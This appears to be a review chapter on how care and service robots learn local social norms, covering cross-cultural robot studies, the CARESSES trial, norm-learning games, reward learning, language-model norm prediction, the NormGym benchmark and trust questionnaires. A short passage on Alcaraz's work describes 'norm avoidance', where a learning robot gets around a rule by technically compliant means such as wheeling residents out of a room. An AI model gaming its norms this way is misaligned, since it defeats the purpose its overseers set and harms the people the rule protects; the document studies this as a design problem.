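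Some reactions to robots seem to vary little between cultures. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, report two experiments with the humanoid robot iCub that researchers ran in Genoa and repeated in Singapore. One used gaze cueing, the tendency to notice something faster when another's eyes have just turned towards it. In the other, participants watched films with the robot, which either greeted them and reacted as a person might, laughing at a funny scene, or beeped like a sensor. In the original experiment, only people who had watched with the humanlike robot became more inclined to explain its behaviour by what it thinks and wants.

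Both experiments replicated in Singapore, but the evidence comes from only two laboratories, and even a successful replication can miss a moderate difference between countries. Still, the method has an advantage over surveys because everyone meets the same machine. A robot can also repeat exactly the same gestures in Genoa and Singapore, which no human actor could do. Marchesi and her colleagues think the role of culture in such reactions remains unclear, partly because earlier studies used different methods in different places.

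### How people treat an artificial partner

What people say about robots may not predict how they treat them, so Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play games for money against either another person or an AI program. They compared these players with 604 people in the United States who had played the same games in an earlier study.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player, knowing that her partner has trusted her, then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. The AI cooperated about as often as human players had in the same role.

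| Share who cooperated | With a human | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Americans were much more willing to take advantage of a machine that had cooperated with them than of a person who had. Most of the American second players (83%) had predicted that the machine would cooperate, so an expectation that it would cheat does not explain the difference. Karpus and colleagues call this pattern algorithm exploitation. They predicted that it would also appear in Japan, perhaps in a weaker form, but the differences there were not significant.

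Participants then rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while the Japanese felt about equally guilty in both cases. The guilt may explain the behaviour, but the study shows only that the two are associated. The researchers also mention that Japanese players may have worried more about their reputation, or may have been more likely to imagine a human who would benefit from the AI's points.

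Karpus and colleagues write in their abstract that exploitation is "absent in Japan", but their data don't support so strong a claim. Japanese second players cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by ten percentage points. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed in Japan across the two games. The evidence for a gap between the countries is better, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the gap was in the same direction but was not significant.

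The result doesn't reflect a general difference between East and West either. According to Karpus and colleagues, people in China have been more accepting of mistreating automated vehicles than of mistreating vehicles with human drivers, which is closer to the American pattern. Some reactions to machines are also similar in Japan and the United States, including how people blamed a robot that was reluctant to intervene.

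For a care robot, such a difference would be a fact about its surroundings. Suppose a robot always gives way in corridors, and visitors take advantage of this in one country but not in another. The robot in the first country will deliver medicine late. Its designers could program it to give way a little less often there without changing any principle, because the aim in both countries is to deliver the medicine on time. But the players in the experiment faced a program without a body, whose points benefited nobody. It is uncertain whether people who take points from such a program would also push past a robot carrying somebody's heart medicine.

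### A care robot with a cultural profile

Even where cultures differ, a robot matched to its users' culture may not serve them better. Roboticists have recommended matching a robot's greetings, gestures and facial expressions to the nationality of its users, but few have tested what users gain from it. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports on 33 residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Fifteen identified mainly with English culture, fifteen with Indian culture and three with Japanese culture. Their average age was 82.

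The researchers randomly assigned the residents to three groups. Twelve received a Pepper robot, a talking humanoid 1.2 metres tall, with the full cultural software. Eleven received a Pepper with a more limited version, and ten received their usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call relatives. They didn't know which version they had.

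The full version of the robot started with a profile of English, Indian or Japanese culture. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. The limited version had no profile and guessed, so it might bow to the same resident and ask whether he enjoyed sumo wrestling. Both versions remembered his answers and adjusted to him in the second week, but only the full version generalized from them. If he said he liked sumo, it would infer that he might enjoy other things from Japan.

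The researchers measured health and wellbeing with a standard questionnaire, the SF-36, and loneliness with another. The residents with a robot did significantly better than those with usual care only on emotional wellbeing, which the SF-36 scores from 0 to 100.

| Group | Emotional wellbeing before | Emotional wellbeing after |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with full cultural software | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Robot with limited version | 74.2 | 74.9 |
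| Usual care | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the full version and usual care was significant (p = 0.019), as was the difference between both robot groups together and usual care (p = 0.031). Most of the gap comes from the ten residents without a robot, whose scores fell by 15 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. The researchers compared twelve outcomes between the full version and usual care. If the robot had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46%. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is different, but one significant result among twelve is weak evidence.

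More importantly, these comparisons don't test the cultural part. Residents with the full version may have benefited from company, music or novelty, which the limited version offered too. Comparing the two robots does test it, and the trial found no significant advantage for the full version. The difference came close to significance on how far emotional problems kept residents from their usual activities (p = 0.066). The paper's text also reports p = 0.065 for overall mental health, but one of its tables gives that figure for the comparison with usual care. After two weeks, residents rated the full version's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the limited version's at 21.3. The limited version did almost as well even though it asked English pensioners about sumo, while the full version knew about football. This may be because both soon learned what each person liked.

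The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. It also can't show whether a profile's effect differs between cultures, because only three participants were Japanese. The profiles consisted largely of conventions, such as how to greet someone and what to talk about. The researchers could have included medication reminders but left them out because of ethical concerns. The trial therefore did not test the cultural differences that would matter when a daughter asks about a missed dose.

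### Countries are not cultures

Most of this research sorts people by country. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that they use "culture" to mean country of residence, and that language, economic circumstances or politics could also explain their results. In the CARESSES trial, the Indian participants lived in English care homes, so a robot that judged culture by country of residence would have treated them as English. The researchers instead asked residents which culture they primarily identified with, although this still allowed each person only one.

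The difference between the two countries is large by the standards of this research, but it is a poor guide to how any one person will behave, because people within a country also differ a great deal. In the Trust game, 34% of Americans cooperated with the AI and 44% of Japanese players exploited it. A designer who assumed that Japanese people cooperate with machines and Americans exploit them would be wrong about more than a third of the players.

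Designers face the same problem when they use published scores for national culture. The best known are those of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who rated countries on dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. A programmer can easily look up a country's scores and adjust a robot's manner to match, but the scores are national averages. A high score for acceptance of unequal power doesn't show that a particular resident wants a robot to obey her son. Scores for tightness or individualistic morality can be misused in the same way. A robot that relies on such scores treats people according to a stereotype, even if the stereotype is statistically accurate.

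Designers can reply that a robot has to start somewhere, and that a first guess based on the resident's background should be better than one based on nothing. The resident can then correct it, as in CARESSES. This is a good reply for topics of conversation, because a robot that brings up football with an English resident who hates it only wastes a few seconds. It is less convincing for norms about privacy or authority. If a robot assumes that an Indian family shares all health information and tells the daughter about her mother's missed dose, a correction comes too late for a mother who wanted to keep it to herself. A robot therefore has more reason to ask first when a wrong guess would have worse consequences.

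The samples are another weakness. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' 90-society survey were 27 years old on average, and at least 55% were students. Karpus and colleagues recruited their Japanese players, who were about 45 on average, from an online labour market. Two of Eriksson and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about their sample. Students and other participants hardly differed in individualistic morality, and the societies' average views on homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those in representative surveys. But these results concern broad values, and the researchers did not check whether people in their eighties would rate everyday behaviour the same way.

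Reactions to robots are also hard to compare between cultures because people have to imagine the robot, as in the experiments with written stories, and what they imagine may depend on their country. In the student survey that Louie and colleagues describe, Japanese students tended to assume that humanoid robots have human characteristics and should therefore have social roles. If students elsewhere did not assume this, some of the difference in attitudes might come from the robots in each country's factories and films, and might disappear once everyone had met the same robot.

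### Designing with the people who will use the robot

Louie and colleagues think that designers should stop trying to work out a culture's preferences from outside. Few people are aware of how their own culture shapes what they like and what makes them uncomfortable, so a questionnaire will miss much of this influence. People also belong to several communities at once and change as they move between them. No national profile would fit a classroom with children from many countries.

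Some researchers adopt "culturally localized user experience" (CLUE), a framework developed by the design scholar Huatong Sun that treats culture as flexible and dependent on context. Designers work with local users, whom they treat as experts on their own lives, through repeated cycles of designing, testing and revising. Users can change what the robot does and how it looks, instead of only rating what the designers have already made.

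Louie and colleagues asked 95 pupils from 17 language backgrounds, 39 parents and 8 educators in a school district in the north-west of the United States what they expected of a robot that would help children learn English. When shown pictures of six robots, many pupils and parents chose Nao, a small humanoid, because it looked smart or like a real person. Some rejected another robot, Dragonbot, as scary before they knew what it could do.

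Many Chinese parents wanted the robot to be an educational tool, not a toy, while some Spanish-speaking parents hoped it would also support their children emotionally. These families were at the same schools in the United States, so a robot set up for the country as a whole would have missed this difference. Several groups shared other views. Parents thought shy children would be less embarrassed to practise with a robot, and both parents and teachers worried that robots might replace teachers.

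This first study shows that designers learn things from users that they would not find in national scores. It doesn't show that a robot designed this way works better, because nobody compared it with one designed in the usual way. A teacher attended some of the parents' interviews and helped translate, so some parents may have been polite about an idea that the school seemed to favour. Louie and colleagues also describe parents by their home language, and a label like "Chinese parents" can become a stereotype as easily as a country score can.

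With participation, the robot adapts to the people in one building rather than to a nation, and those people have a say in the result. In a care home, designers might show residents, relatives and nurses how the robot would respond to the daughter's question, let them object, and return with a revised version. This would reveal disagreements that a national average hides, such as a son and a daughter-in-law who each believe the decision is theirs. It would take more time than loading a profile, and the home would have to repeat it as residents come and go. Those who speak up in a meeting may not represent those who stay in their rooms, so designers would need to talk to some residents alone, especially about what their families should not hear.

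## How can a robot learn the norms of a new place?

Designers can get a first list of norms by surveying the care home or holding a series of meetings with the people who live and work there. The list will have gaps and will go out of date, so the robot has to keep learning. It might learn from people's corrections, from rewards and penalties, or from watching others. It might also start with norms that come from the text used to train its software or from settings that somebody chose.

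### Correction in a game

Malle and colleagues propose a cycle that begins with the starting norm base. Before any robot enters the building, a program without a body uses it to play a "Norm Learning Game" with people from the community. A round might go like this:

1. A teacher tells the program where it is and what to do, for example that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication.
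2. The program looks up the norms for that context and proposes a series of actions, which includes entering Ms Jones's room because the door is open.
3. The teacher objects that the robot should announce itself first.
4. The program keeps both actions in its list but gives more force to announcing itself.

The corrections turn the starting norm base into a "refined norm base". The designers then make the game harder by requiring the program to recognise contexts from photographs and later video, understand spoken corrections, and control a simulated robot in virtual reality. The physical robot starts work only once the program follows norms reliably, and it keeps updating its norms after that.

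The game is particularly useful for learning prohibitions. People in a well-run home rarely break them, so a robot could watch for months without discovering one. In the game, the program can propose reading out the names of tablets at lunch and learn from the objection without embarrassing anyone. The program also collects corrections from many teachers, so it can be used to find contradictions between them. If nurses say that the daughter may hear about a missed dose and residents say that she may not, the designers will know about the disagreement before the robot acts on either view.

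However, teachers can correct only what the program proposes, so errors in situations that nobody thinks to test go uncorrected. In the first version of the game, the teacher also names the context, which nobody will do for a robot in a real corridor. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot could use image recognition to identify about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room. It would then have to distinguish variants of the same context, such as a patient's room with and without a visitor. They published the cycle in 2020 as a proposal and reported no results from the game, so it is unclear how many rounds a robot would need or how well what it learned would apply in a real building.

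### What a reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the highest total. Engineers could teach norms this way by turning people's approval into positive numbers and their disapproval into negative ones.

Malle and colleagues object that plain reward learning cannot separate personal tastes from norms. Suppose that a resident frowns when the robot brings her tea without milk, and frowns just as much when it names her tablets at lunch. The robot records −1 both times and learns to avoid both actions, which works as long as it serves only her. But milk is her personal taste, whereas people in the home demand that everyone keep quiet about tablets. With the next resident, the robot should drop the first lesson and keep the second, but it cannot tell which is which from two identical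 numbers. Malle and colleagues add that such a reward also fails to separate what someone intended from what happened.

If most residents give the same penalty, the robot may have found a norm or only a widespread preference. Nearly all residents might frown at cold tea, for example, without demanding that the others drink theirs hot. Some learning methods have a similar limitation because they check how common a behaviour is. The robot would learn more by checking whether people object on each other's behalf. If a resident protests when the robot names her neighbour's tablets, she is demanding something that goes beyond her own comfort. To use this evidence, the robot has to record who objected to what, which a single number can't represent.

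*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* raises two further problems with reinforcement learning. The robot learns by trial and error, so it could upset residents while learning what upsets them. Engineers could let it practise in a simulated home, but building a realistic one may be as hard as writing down the norms. The robot also learns how to behave without representing the norms themselves, so it can't tell the daughter which norm kept it from answering her or notice that two norms conflict.

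Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, likewise points out that penalties may make a program comply without guaranteeing what it has learned. His design adds a set of advisers to the learning program. Each adviser represents a stakeholder and argues about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the program learns from the resulting verdicts. This makes the reasons for a verdict visible, but the program may still learn to get around the norms, a problem Alcaraz calls "norm avoidance". For instance, a robot that must not name tablets in front of others might learn to wheel the neighbours out of the dining room first. It would break no rule by doing so, much as the Ik hunters broke no rule about sharing when they hunted alone.

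Malle and colleagues would express the robot's goals as norms, rather than expressing norms as rewards. For example, "be efficient" could be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3, which the robot weighs on the same scale as politeness and its other norms. The robot would be penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for following one. Otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibited things it is not doing at any given moment, such as crashing into each object in the room.

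### Inferring rules from what others do

A new nurse learns many of a home's norms by watching her colleagues. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists four kinds of evidence she could use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The norm, and sometimes its force | People rarely state norms |
| Patterns of behaviour | What most people do | The pattern may be a habit or a preference |
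| Consequences | Whether people act against their own interest or for the benefit of others | The observer has to work out people's goals |
| Approval and disapproval | That someone has broken a norm, and how serious it is | Disapproval is rare where people follow the norms |

The consequences of people's actions can help a robot distinguish norms from preferences. Everyone in a queue would rather be served at once, so their waiting suggests a norm. When the paper appeared in 2019, no algorithm could use this kind of evidence, because doing so required comparing what people did with what they gave up.

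Another existing method for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what others do and works out which rewards they seem to be pursuing. This can go wrong when people have different roles. A program that watched a classroom might conclude that the teacher is breaking the norms by standing and talking while everyone else sits and listens.

A robot can also treat possible rules as hypotheses and update their probabilities, an approach computer scientists have used to model communities with shared norms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the home's dining room has two doors, and the robot starts with a 10% probability that a norm forbids the garden door. It expects half of the people to use that door if there is no such norm, and only 5% if there is. It then sees five people in a row use the other door. This is about 25 times as likely if the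 norm exists, since (0.95 / 0.5)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 25, so the probability of the norm rises to 73%.

Suppose a sixth person comes in through the garden door, and that people rebuke half of those who break a norm but only 1% of those who don't. The probability that she has broken a norm rises to 93% if someone rebukes her and falls to 12% if nobody does.

In this example, the robot learns about a prohibition mainly by watching people comply with it. It can do this because it already has an idea of what people would do without the norm. If 95% of people avoided the garden door just because it was further away, the robot would learn nothing from the first five people. To learn from compliance, the robot therefore needs to know a good deal about what people want.

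### Norms from training text

A robot that runs on a language model knows some norms from the start, because the model has learned from what people write about what is polite, rude or forbidden. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an early system of this kind. The researchers trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, gathered from many people. Users could type in a short description of a situation and get a verdict. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was acceptable, and that killing one to please a child was wrong.

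On situations from the same collection that it had not seen in training, Delphi's judgments matched people's 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model. Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's low score as evidence that machines need explicit moral teaching, but they acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and reproduced social biases. Delphi's verdicts also did not belong to any particular community, so they lacked the S in the tuple that defines a norm.

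By 2025, general-purpose models could predict everyday norms well without a dedicated system like Delphi. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The study also had 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average ratings, and compared the models' errors with each participant's distance from the average.

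| Model | Average error in points | Participants whose ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants had to answer in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the models still came closer to the average than 96.0% to 99.6% of participants did.

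This doesn't show that the models know American norms better than Americans do, because the two had different tasks. In Bicchieri's terms, the participants reported what they themselves thought people should do, while the models estimated what others think, in this case the average opinion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may know that most people disapprove, but the comparison counts her opinion as an error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard, but they agree that a direct test would give both the same prediction task.

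Even so, average errors of less than one point on a ten-point scale are small. Some individual errors were larger. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while participants gave it 6.43 on average. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants had hymns and scripture in mind, and that the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. All four models also underrated mumbling at the cinema, which may be the most considerate way to talk there.

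The models tended to make the same mistakes, and their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. If a designer checked one model's answer by asking another, agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than it seems.

A model's predictions could still save a lot of work in the care home. Designers could ask it to rate every action the robot can perform in every context, use the ratings as a draft of the starting norm base, and let residents and staff correct the draft in the game. They should expect more errors outside the United States, since Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms. They should also expect errors about anything peculiar to the home, because nobody has written about it.

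### Settings for a person or a home

Some decisions depend less on the community's norms than on how one person wants to be treated, and designers can leave these as adjustable settings. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a care robot that faces a version of the missed dose. A resident snoozes a reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take her medicine. The robot can remind her again, only record what happened, or alert an off-site care worker.

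Two fixed rules require the robot to obey the resident and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot can derive possible exceptions to these rules from example cases that an experienced care practitioner has judged. Three settings then determine which exceptions it accepts: the weight given to her autonomy, the weight given to her wellbeing, and the amount of risk allowed.

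Ramanayake and Nallur compared four combinations of settings. If the resident had missed a single painkiller, the settings mattered:

- A robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk gave up after several reminders and only recorded the missed dose.
- A robot that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept on reminding her.
- A robot that valued wellbeing and tolerated risk alerted the care worker after she had twice acknowledged a reminder without taking the tablet.

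If she didn't take her insulin after her first acknowledgement, all of the robots alerted the care worker immediately. They did the same with blood pressure medication if she had already missed two doses. The settings therefore changed the robots' behaviour only where the practitioner's judgments allowed an exception.

Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to rate the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, taking each robot's settings into account. The ethicists mostly gave scores between 3 and 5, but a high score may mean only that the robot did what its settings implied. One ethicist expected the two robots that strongly favoured autonomy to go further, even against the practitioner's judgment. The evidence is also limited because the resident was a simple program that never took her medicine.

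In Ramanayake and Nallur's examples, the care facility chooses the settings. The case for letting the resident choose is stronger when the choice mainly affects her own body, as with a painkiller. But her settings also affect other people. A care worker who receives no alert may later have to answer for what happened, and two residents at the same table may want opposite things from one robot.

Three settings also can't express every reasonable outlook. A resident who fears pain more than an early death might want the robot to report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed blood pressure tablet. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that no combination of the settings would make it do this.

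### Settling conflicts between norms

Some of the robot's norms will conflict, however it acquires them. Malle and his co-authors propose that it choose the action that violates norms least. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) turned this idea into a planning method for robots that can't be sure what their actions will lead to.

Each norm has a weight *w* and a condition that should hold over time, such as "no human is ever injured". A robot that can't satisfy all its norms may suspend one, but it pays the norm's weight for every time step of the suspension. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost:

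cost = Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(t)

Here s<sub>i</sub>(t) is 1 if the robot suspends norm *i* at time *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the tests, makes later violations count slightly less. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether a future wrong should count for less than a present one.

They tested the method on a simulated cleaning robot with four norms.

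| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one test, the robot finds broken glass in one room while a person is talking on the phone in the other. If it ignores the glass, the person may walk in and get hurt, which gives an expected penalty of at least 5,001. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. The robot can also warn the person and leave the glass on the floor, which carries a penalty of 3.96 for probably interrupting the call and 100 for never cleaning the room again. That total of 103.96 is the lowest of the three, so the robot interrupts the call.

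We can try the same calculation with forces on Malle's scale. Suppose a library robot sees a reader walking backwards towards an open hatch in the floor while looking up at the shelves. She will fall unless the robot warns her in time. It can say nothing, shout across the reading room, or drive over and warn her quietly, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving in time. The invented forces are −0.6 for shouting in the reading room and +0.9 for warning people of danger. The last column replaces them with two of the cleaning robot's weights, 5 for the disturbance and 40,000 for the injury.

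| Option | What goes wrong | Expected cost with the forces | Expected cost with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | She falls without a warning | 0.9 | 40,000 |
| Shout | The robot disturbs the readers | 0.6 | 5 |
| Drive over | She falls in half of all cases | 0.45 | 20,000 |

If the robot could only shout or stay silent, it would shout under either set of numbers. When it can also drive over quietly, the two sets lead to different choices. Using the forces, the robot drives over, leaving an even chance that the reader falls, which almost nobody would want.

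The forces put the two norms in the right order, but the order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. No force can be greater than 1, so a serious fall counts for only one and a half times as much as a shout. Force measures how strongly people demand something, not how bad it is when the demand goes unmet. A robot that has to weigh probabilities therefore also needs a measure of harm, which a survey of norms doesn't supply.

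Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires designers to set the norms and their weights beforehand. Planning time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, so the robot could not consider a large set of norms all at once. Activating only the norms of the current context, as Malle and colleagues intend, would help. They also suggest a threshold of force that determines when the robot must consult a supervisor before trading norms off. Consulting a supervisor would work for the daughter's question about the missed dose, but it would take too long to prevent the reader's fall in the library.

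### Learning a norm that nobody has written down

The hardest norms to learn are those that nobody states and that appear in no training text. *NormGym*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI models can learn them. It opens with a care home worker on their first day, who must find out where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel.

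In the test, a newcomer enters a simple grid world laid out as a place such as a café or a clothing store. The world contains six to ten characters, including the newcomer, and their shirt colours show which of three social groups they belong to. An AI model controls the newcomer, and fixed scripts control the others. Each character has its own goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm, from a set of 50 in four families, applies to everyone.

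| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Do not enter a marked zone |
| Procedure | 11 | Visit a certain zone before sitting down |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Take the seats in a fixed order |

Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by relying on ordinary manners it has already learned. Characters can break the norm, but anyone who does immediately gets a red X that everybody can see.

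The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each step, the model updates a written statement of the norm it has inferred. Li and colleagues then freeze this statement and test the model in new episodes with different starting positions and goals, in both the layout it has seen and an unfamiliar one. To succeed, the model must complete its task without breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model that takes it fails.

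| | Success in the seen layout | Success in unseen layouts | Goals reached in the seen layout, with or without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Li and colleagues also trained programs from scratch by reinforcement learning, for a million steps per norm. The better of two versions reached 12.7% success in the seen layout but only 2.0% in unseen ones, so most of what it learned did not transfer to new floor plans.

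The stronger models mostly had no trouble with the task itself. GPT-5.6 Sol struggled mainly with working out the norm rather than following it, since its success rate more than doubled once Li and colleagues told it what the norm was. Some kinds of norm were harder than others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.4% of the seen-layout episodes with access norms but only 30.3% of those with allocation norms, where it had to keep track of who was entitled to what.

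Li and colleagues based the human figure of 88% on only the best performance for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people on average attempted each one. The figure was included to show that people can solve the task. A typical person may do considerably worse, so the results don't show that people generally beat the best model by 33 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' statements of the norm improved most after the models' own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after others complied. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that characters must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 moves that contradicted this, and nobody penalised them, but the model kept this rule until it received a penalty itself. Human participants reported relying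 mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

The set-up may have contributed to this difference. The models had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour, so they kept losing evidence of compliance. This can't be the whole explanation, because even ten steps would have contained about thirty of the moves that contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's theory.

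Additional training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training had the model both choose permitted actions and judge whether other characters' actions broke the norm. It raised success in the seen layout from 0% to 13.7%. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models might gain more from such training, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

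Learning norms in a real care home would be harder in some ways than in NormGym, where the norms never change and each penalty is public, immediate and unmistakable. An offended resident may say nothing at the time and complain to her daughter the next day, when the robot can't easily connect the complaint to what it did. But a home would also be easier in some ways, because many of its norms have a purpose that a model could guess, and the robot could ask about them, while the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait.

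The models and tasks differ, but the contrast with Strimling and colleagues' results is still large. In their study, language models came very close to the average American's view of what is appropriate on a bus, but stronger models failed in almost half of the episodes or more when the norm belonged to one small community. A robot could therefore arrive at the care home knowing that people should lower their voices in a library, but take weeks to learn that nobody sits in the armchair by the window before lunch.

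The most practical remedy is to tell the robot the local norms, since GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it was given the norm. Surveys and correction games are therefore worth the time even when the robot has a capable language model. But residents can tell the robot only about norms that come to mind. A robot that learns mainly from its own violations would have to break the remaining norms before it could learn them.

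## Do trust and social cues show that a robot is behaving well?

A robot that learns norms partly by breaking them needs people to show it when it has broken one. A care home can't have someone observe its robot all day, but it can easily collect two kinds of evidence. Managers can ask residents and staff how much they trust the robot, and the robot can detect frowns, raised voices and people moving away. But both kinds of evidence are about people's reactions, and people sometimes react well to bad conduct or badly to good conduct.

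### Several judgments under one word

A resident may trust the robot to bring the right tablets but not to keep quiet about them. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire that tries to separate such judgments. They began with 62 words related to trust and asked people to place each on a scale between "capacity trust", the belief that an agent can complete a task, and "personal trust", the belief that it will not put you at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups they chose themselves, and the results pointed to a fifth dimension, benevolence. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 items of the current version.

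| Broad factor | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | Reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | Competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | Ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | Transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | Benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

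Respondents can also answer "Does Not Fit", which they do more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Without this option, a low score for "has integrity" could mean either that the robot seems dishonest or that the question makes no sense to the respondent.

It is less clear that people make five separate judgments about any particular robot. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the dimensions often correlate above 0.5, and that statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. Ullman and Malle found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. They analysed the answers of 759 people who read about a robot in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, rated it, and then read that its behaviour had changed for better or worse. Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, and so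 did ratings of ethics and sincerity. It therefore seems safer to assume that people make two judgments, one about ability and one about morals, than five.

The airport version also shows that a high score on the "ethical" dimension may mean only that people believe the robot follows the local rules. The robot chose suspicious travellers for full-body searches. Ullman and Malle wrote that it now complied with all of the airport's procedures to make it seem more ethical, or that it disregarded them to make it seem less ethical. Ratings of its ethics changed accordingly. But if the procedures had singled out travellers by religion, the robot that disregarded them would have behaved better.

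Moral trust also depends on who is acting. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, had people read a version of the trolley problem in which a repairman asked an assistant for advice. On average, people rated their moral trust in a human assistant at 4.5 out of 7 and in a robot assistant at 3.7, although both gave the same advice. Trust in their abilities did not differ overall. The study excluded the many participants who thought that a robot can't be blamed at all, so the gap describes people who were willing to judge it. A care home that compared moral trust in its robot with moral trust in its nurses might likewise find a gap that the robot's conduct had not caused.

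Researchers have mostly tested the questionnaire on written descriptions. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that a measure validated this way may not work reliably when people meet an actual robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports one test in a Danish laboratory, where a humanoid robot 32 centimetres tall was made to violate people's trust. Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). The analysis covered only 14 people, so it can't establish that the two kinds of trust reacted differently, but it suggests that the questionnaire can detect changes in trust in live encounters too.

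### Trust while people teach a robot

Trust changes while a robot is still learning, and it affects what the robot learns. In the experiment in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct it or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. They switched between them depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had learned so far. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, also include the teacher's emerging trust among these factors. The same mistake may therefore bring different feedback from a teacher who has come to trust the robot than from one who has not, and a program that treats every correction only as evidence of the norm does not account for this difference.

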